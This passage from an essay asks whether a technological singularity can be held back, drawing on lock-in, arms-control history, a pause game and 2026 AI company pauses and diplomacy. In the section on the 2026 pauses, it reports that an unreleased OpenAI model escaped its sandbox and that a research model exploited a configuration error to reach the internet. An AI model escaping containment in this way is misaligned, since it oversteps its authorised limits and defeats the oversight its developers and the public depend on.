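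Simultaneous invention shows that one person's refusal to build a technology rarely matters. If Alexander Graham Bell had given up on the telephone, Elisha Gray could have offered his own design. Both men's papers reached the patent office on the same day in 1876. But Bell and Gray were both trying to build a telephone, so their example is little evidence of what happens when most of the people able to build a technology agree not to.

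### Accidents that last

Economists who study lock-in have a different reason to doubt that technology follows a fixed course. Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typists learned the layout that offices already had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Other economists dispute his evidence that a better layout lost, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that example.

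Brian Arthur described it mathematically in a 1989 paper. Suppose half of all customers value computer A at 10 and computer B at 8, while the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each sale of a computer adds 0.1 to its value for later customers, because people write more software for it. Customers arrive in random order and at first buy whichever they prefer. Once A happens to lead by 21 sales, its extra software is worth 2.1, so even people who prefer B buy A from then on. One of the two takes over the market after about 440 sales on average, and which one depends on the order in which customers happen to arrive.

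In 1981, IBM chose an Intel processor for its first personal computer. It could have chosen Motorola's 68000, which many engineers preferred. Programmers wrote software for IBM's machine, customers wanted computers that ran this software, and Intel's x86 instruction set became the standard.

The personal computer would probably have spread even if it had used a Motorola chip. Lock-in is therefore good evidence that a particular design isn't inevitable, but much weaker evidence that its capabilities aren't. An accident could prevent a singularity only if it committed people to a technology incapable of runaway improvement and made the alternatives unattractive to everyone. Lock-in can even make AI development harder to stop, since companies that have built enormous data centres for it want to keep using them.

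### Technologies that people held back

Human cloning is one technology that people have held back. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and a Chinese team reported cloned monkeys in 2018. Thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby, and many countries ban the attempt. This is a poor comparison with AI, however, because few people wanted to clone humans, and a cloned child would give no company or army an advantage. The method was also unreliable, and Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs.

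Biological weapons are a harder test, because a government might expect them to help win a war. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and countries began signing a treaty banning the weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its own programme, as Russia's president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The treaty had no inspections, so the Soviet violation is roughly what Vinge would have predicted.

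An AI programme would be harder to hide, at least for now, because the largest data centres use close to a gigawatt of electricity. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs a gigawatt today would need about four megawatts in five years. A treaty that covered only giant data centres would have to become stricter every year or restrict research on algorithms as well.

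Nuclear weapons are the fairest of these comparisons. They offer an enormous military advantage, and in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Controls have worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are usually made in large plants that inspectors can find. Advanced AI also depends on scarce chips, which a few factories make with machines from one Dutch company.

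But these controls limited the spread of a weapon that already existed. The leading countries kept building bombs, and the United States and the Soviet Union ended up with tens of thousands. To prevent a singularity, those leading in AI would have to hold back too. They would also be giving up more, because AI, unlike a bomb, can earn revenue and help design its successor.

### Can a belief in inevitability make it true?

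In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Fisher and Severini trace the dispute about AI's future to different views of history. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, consider the transformation certain, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, consider it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible.

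Sceptics are similarly divided. Some, like Modis, also make long-range forecasts but use S-curves, while others doubt that anyone can forecast technology so far ahead. Fisher and Severini argue that the two camps differ over questions science cannot settle, such as whether intelligence must be biological and how far ahead anyone can forecast. The remaining question is whether innovations will keep overcoming their bottlenecks.

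Some forecasts of runaway growth have been wrong, and so have some forecasts that growth would level off. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but use in the United States has since reached about 92%.

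Evidence could help answer the question about bottlenecks more than Fisher and Severini acknowledge. The answer depends partly on the returns to research and on how much a shortage of chips matters, and better data would improve estimates of both. Fisher and Severini's argument is stronger for Kurzweil's and Modis's longest trends, where the same record fits either curve.

They also warn that the belief that a singularity is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. If companies and governments are sure that somebody will build the technology, each has a reason to build it first. Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to pause. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one of them.

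| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company continues | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks its rival will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p on average and continuing is worth 2 + p. Pausing is better when p is above two-thirds. Two companies that trust each other will both pause, but they will both race if they become convinced that the race is unstoppable.

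If continuing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, continuing is better whatever the rival does. Trust then makes no difference, and only an outside penalty or reward can stop the race. Vinge assumes a situation like this. Fisher and Severini's warning matters most in the first situation, where a company gains less by continuing alone than it would from a joint pause. Which situation is closer to reality depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of what it builds.

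### What the companies paused in 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. He wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, rules on the pace of AI from democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, the kind of reasoning Fisher and Severini warn about.

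The two companies had by then held back some of their own work.

| Period | Company | What stopped | Limits of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its most advanced models | Over before the next pause began in September |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| November to January (planned) | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research continued |
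| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to make future models more capable, for its first 14 days | Safety, alignment and security work exempt |

OpenAI's pauses followed failures to contain its models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and resumed training.

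Anthropic said that no incident had caused its delay and that it wanted better security and alignment before training the next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI also described a "real competitive cost" to its September pause, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

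Companies in a close race slowed down without waiting for their rivals, which is evidence against the simplest version of Vinge's argument. The evidence is limited because the pauses also served the companies' own interests. A model that breaks into other computers creates legal and commercial problems for its owner, and better security makes it harder for a rival to steal Anthropic's work.

techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that outsiders never saw Anthropic's original schedule and cannot check the delay. However, it also notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-sale filing in October. False statements in such a filing carry legal risks, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

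Pauses this short have little effect on the long-term pace. If Anthropic worked 1.9 times as fast as before, the rate METR measured, but stopped all research for six weeks of the year, it would still make about 1.7 times as much progress that year as at its old pace.

#### Waiting between generations

The 14-day rule is more directly relevant to a runaway because it slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investor pressure to keep up with competitors.

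Requiring a delay before each model can work on its successor limits the number of generations per year. The last column is based on the assumption that each model is twice as capable as the one that built it.

| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Greatest improvement in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | about 67 million-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |

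Any fixed wait removes the singularity date from Solomonoff's series. A 14-day wait would still allow an extraordinary explosion, while 90 days might give people time to notice one. Neither wait limits how much better a single generation can be, and older models could keep working on the next one during it. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety research, a weakness that techtrenches.dev stresses.

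#### A limit on intelligence

On the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. They wanted shared standards that would cap how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities and raise the cap as safety methods improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future.

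OpenAI suggested basing the limits on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees problems with perplexity because companies' figures are hard to compare and it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at research. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

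Zvi Mowshowitz's more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* is that Anthropic hopes to lead the industry so that other companies copy its safety practices, but its lead also encourages those companies to race towards superintelligence. The 2026 pauses changed the timing of that race by weeks, and neither company withdrew from it.

### What governments have agreed

Amodei accepts that voluntary steps are not enough. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes his plan for a federal law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. The law would apply to every American developer, so a careful company would no longer fall behind its domestic rivals.

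An American slowdown would not bind China. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies advanced at the present American rate, the lead would disappear in one to two years. One country can therefore gain some time by slowing down alone, but a long slowdown would require either an agreement or some way to slow the other country.

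President Trump has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Courts cannot enforce the accord, and it did not require anyone to stop training. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence but that people had to watch it carefully, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. One member of Congress, the Democrat Yassamin Ansari, called that month for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but her proposal is far from becoming law.

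The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on superintelligence. The talks would begin by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists aims that include sharing methods for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. These measures set no limits themselves, but they could make a later agreement on limits easier, because countries that can test models and report accidents are better able to check whether a limit is working.

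After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement included this. The two leaders also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

The firmest government restrictions on AI are still those that countries impose on rivals. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such controls fit Vinge's picture of governments competing for an advantage. They also suggest that a government can slow AI development by restricting the supply of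 chips, and a US-China treaty would probably rely on the same method. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December, with their dispute over chips unresolved.
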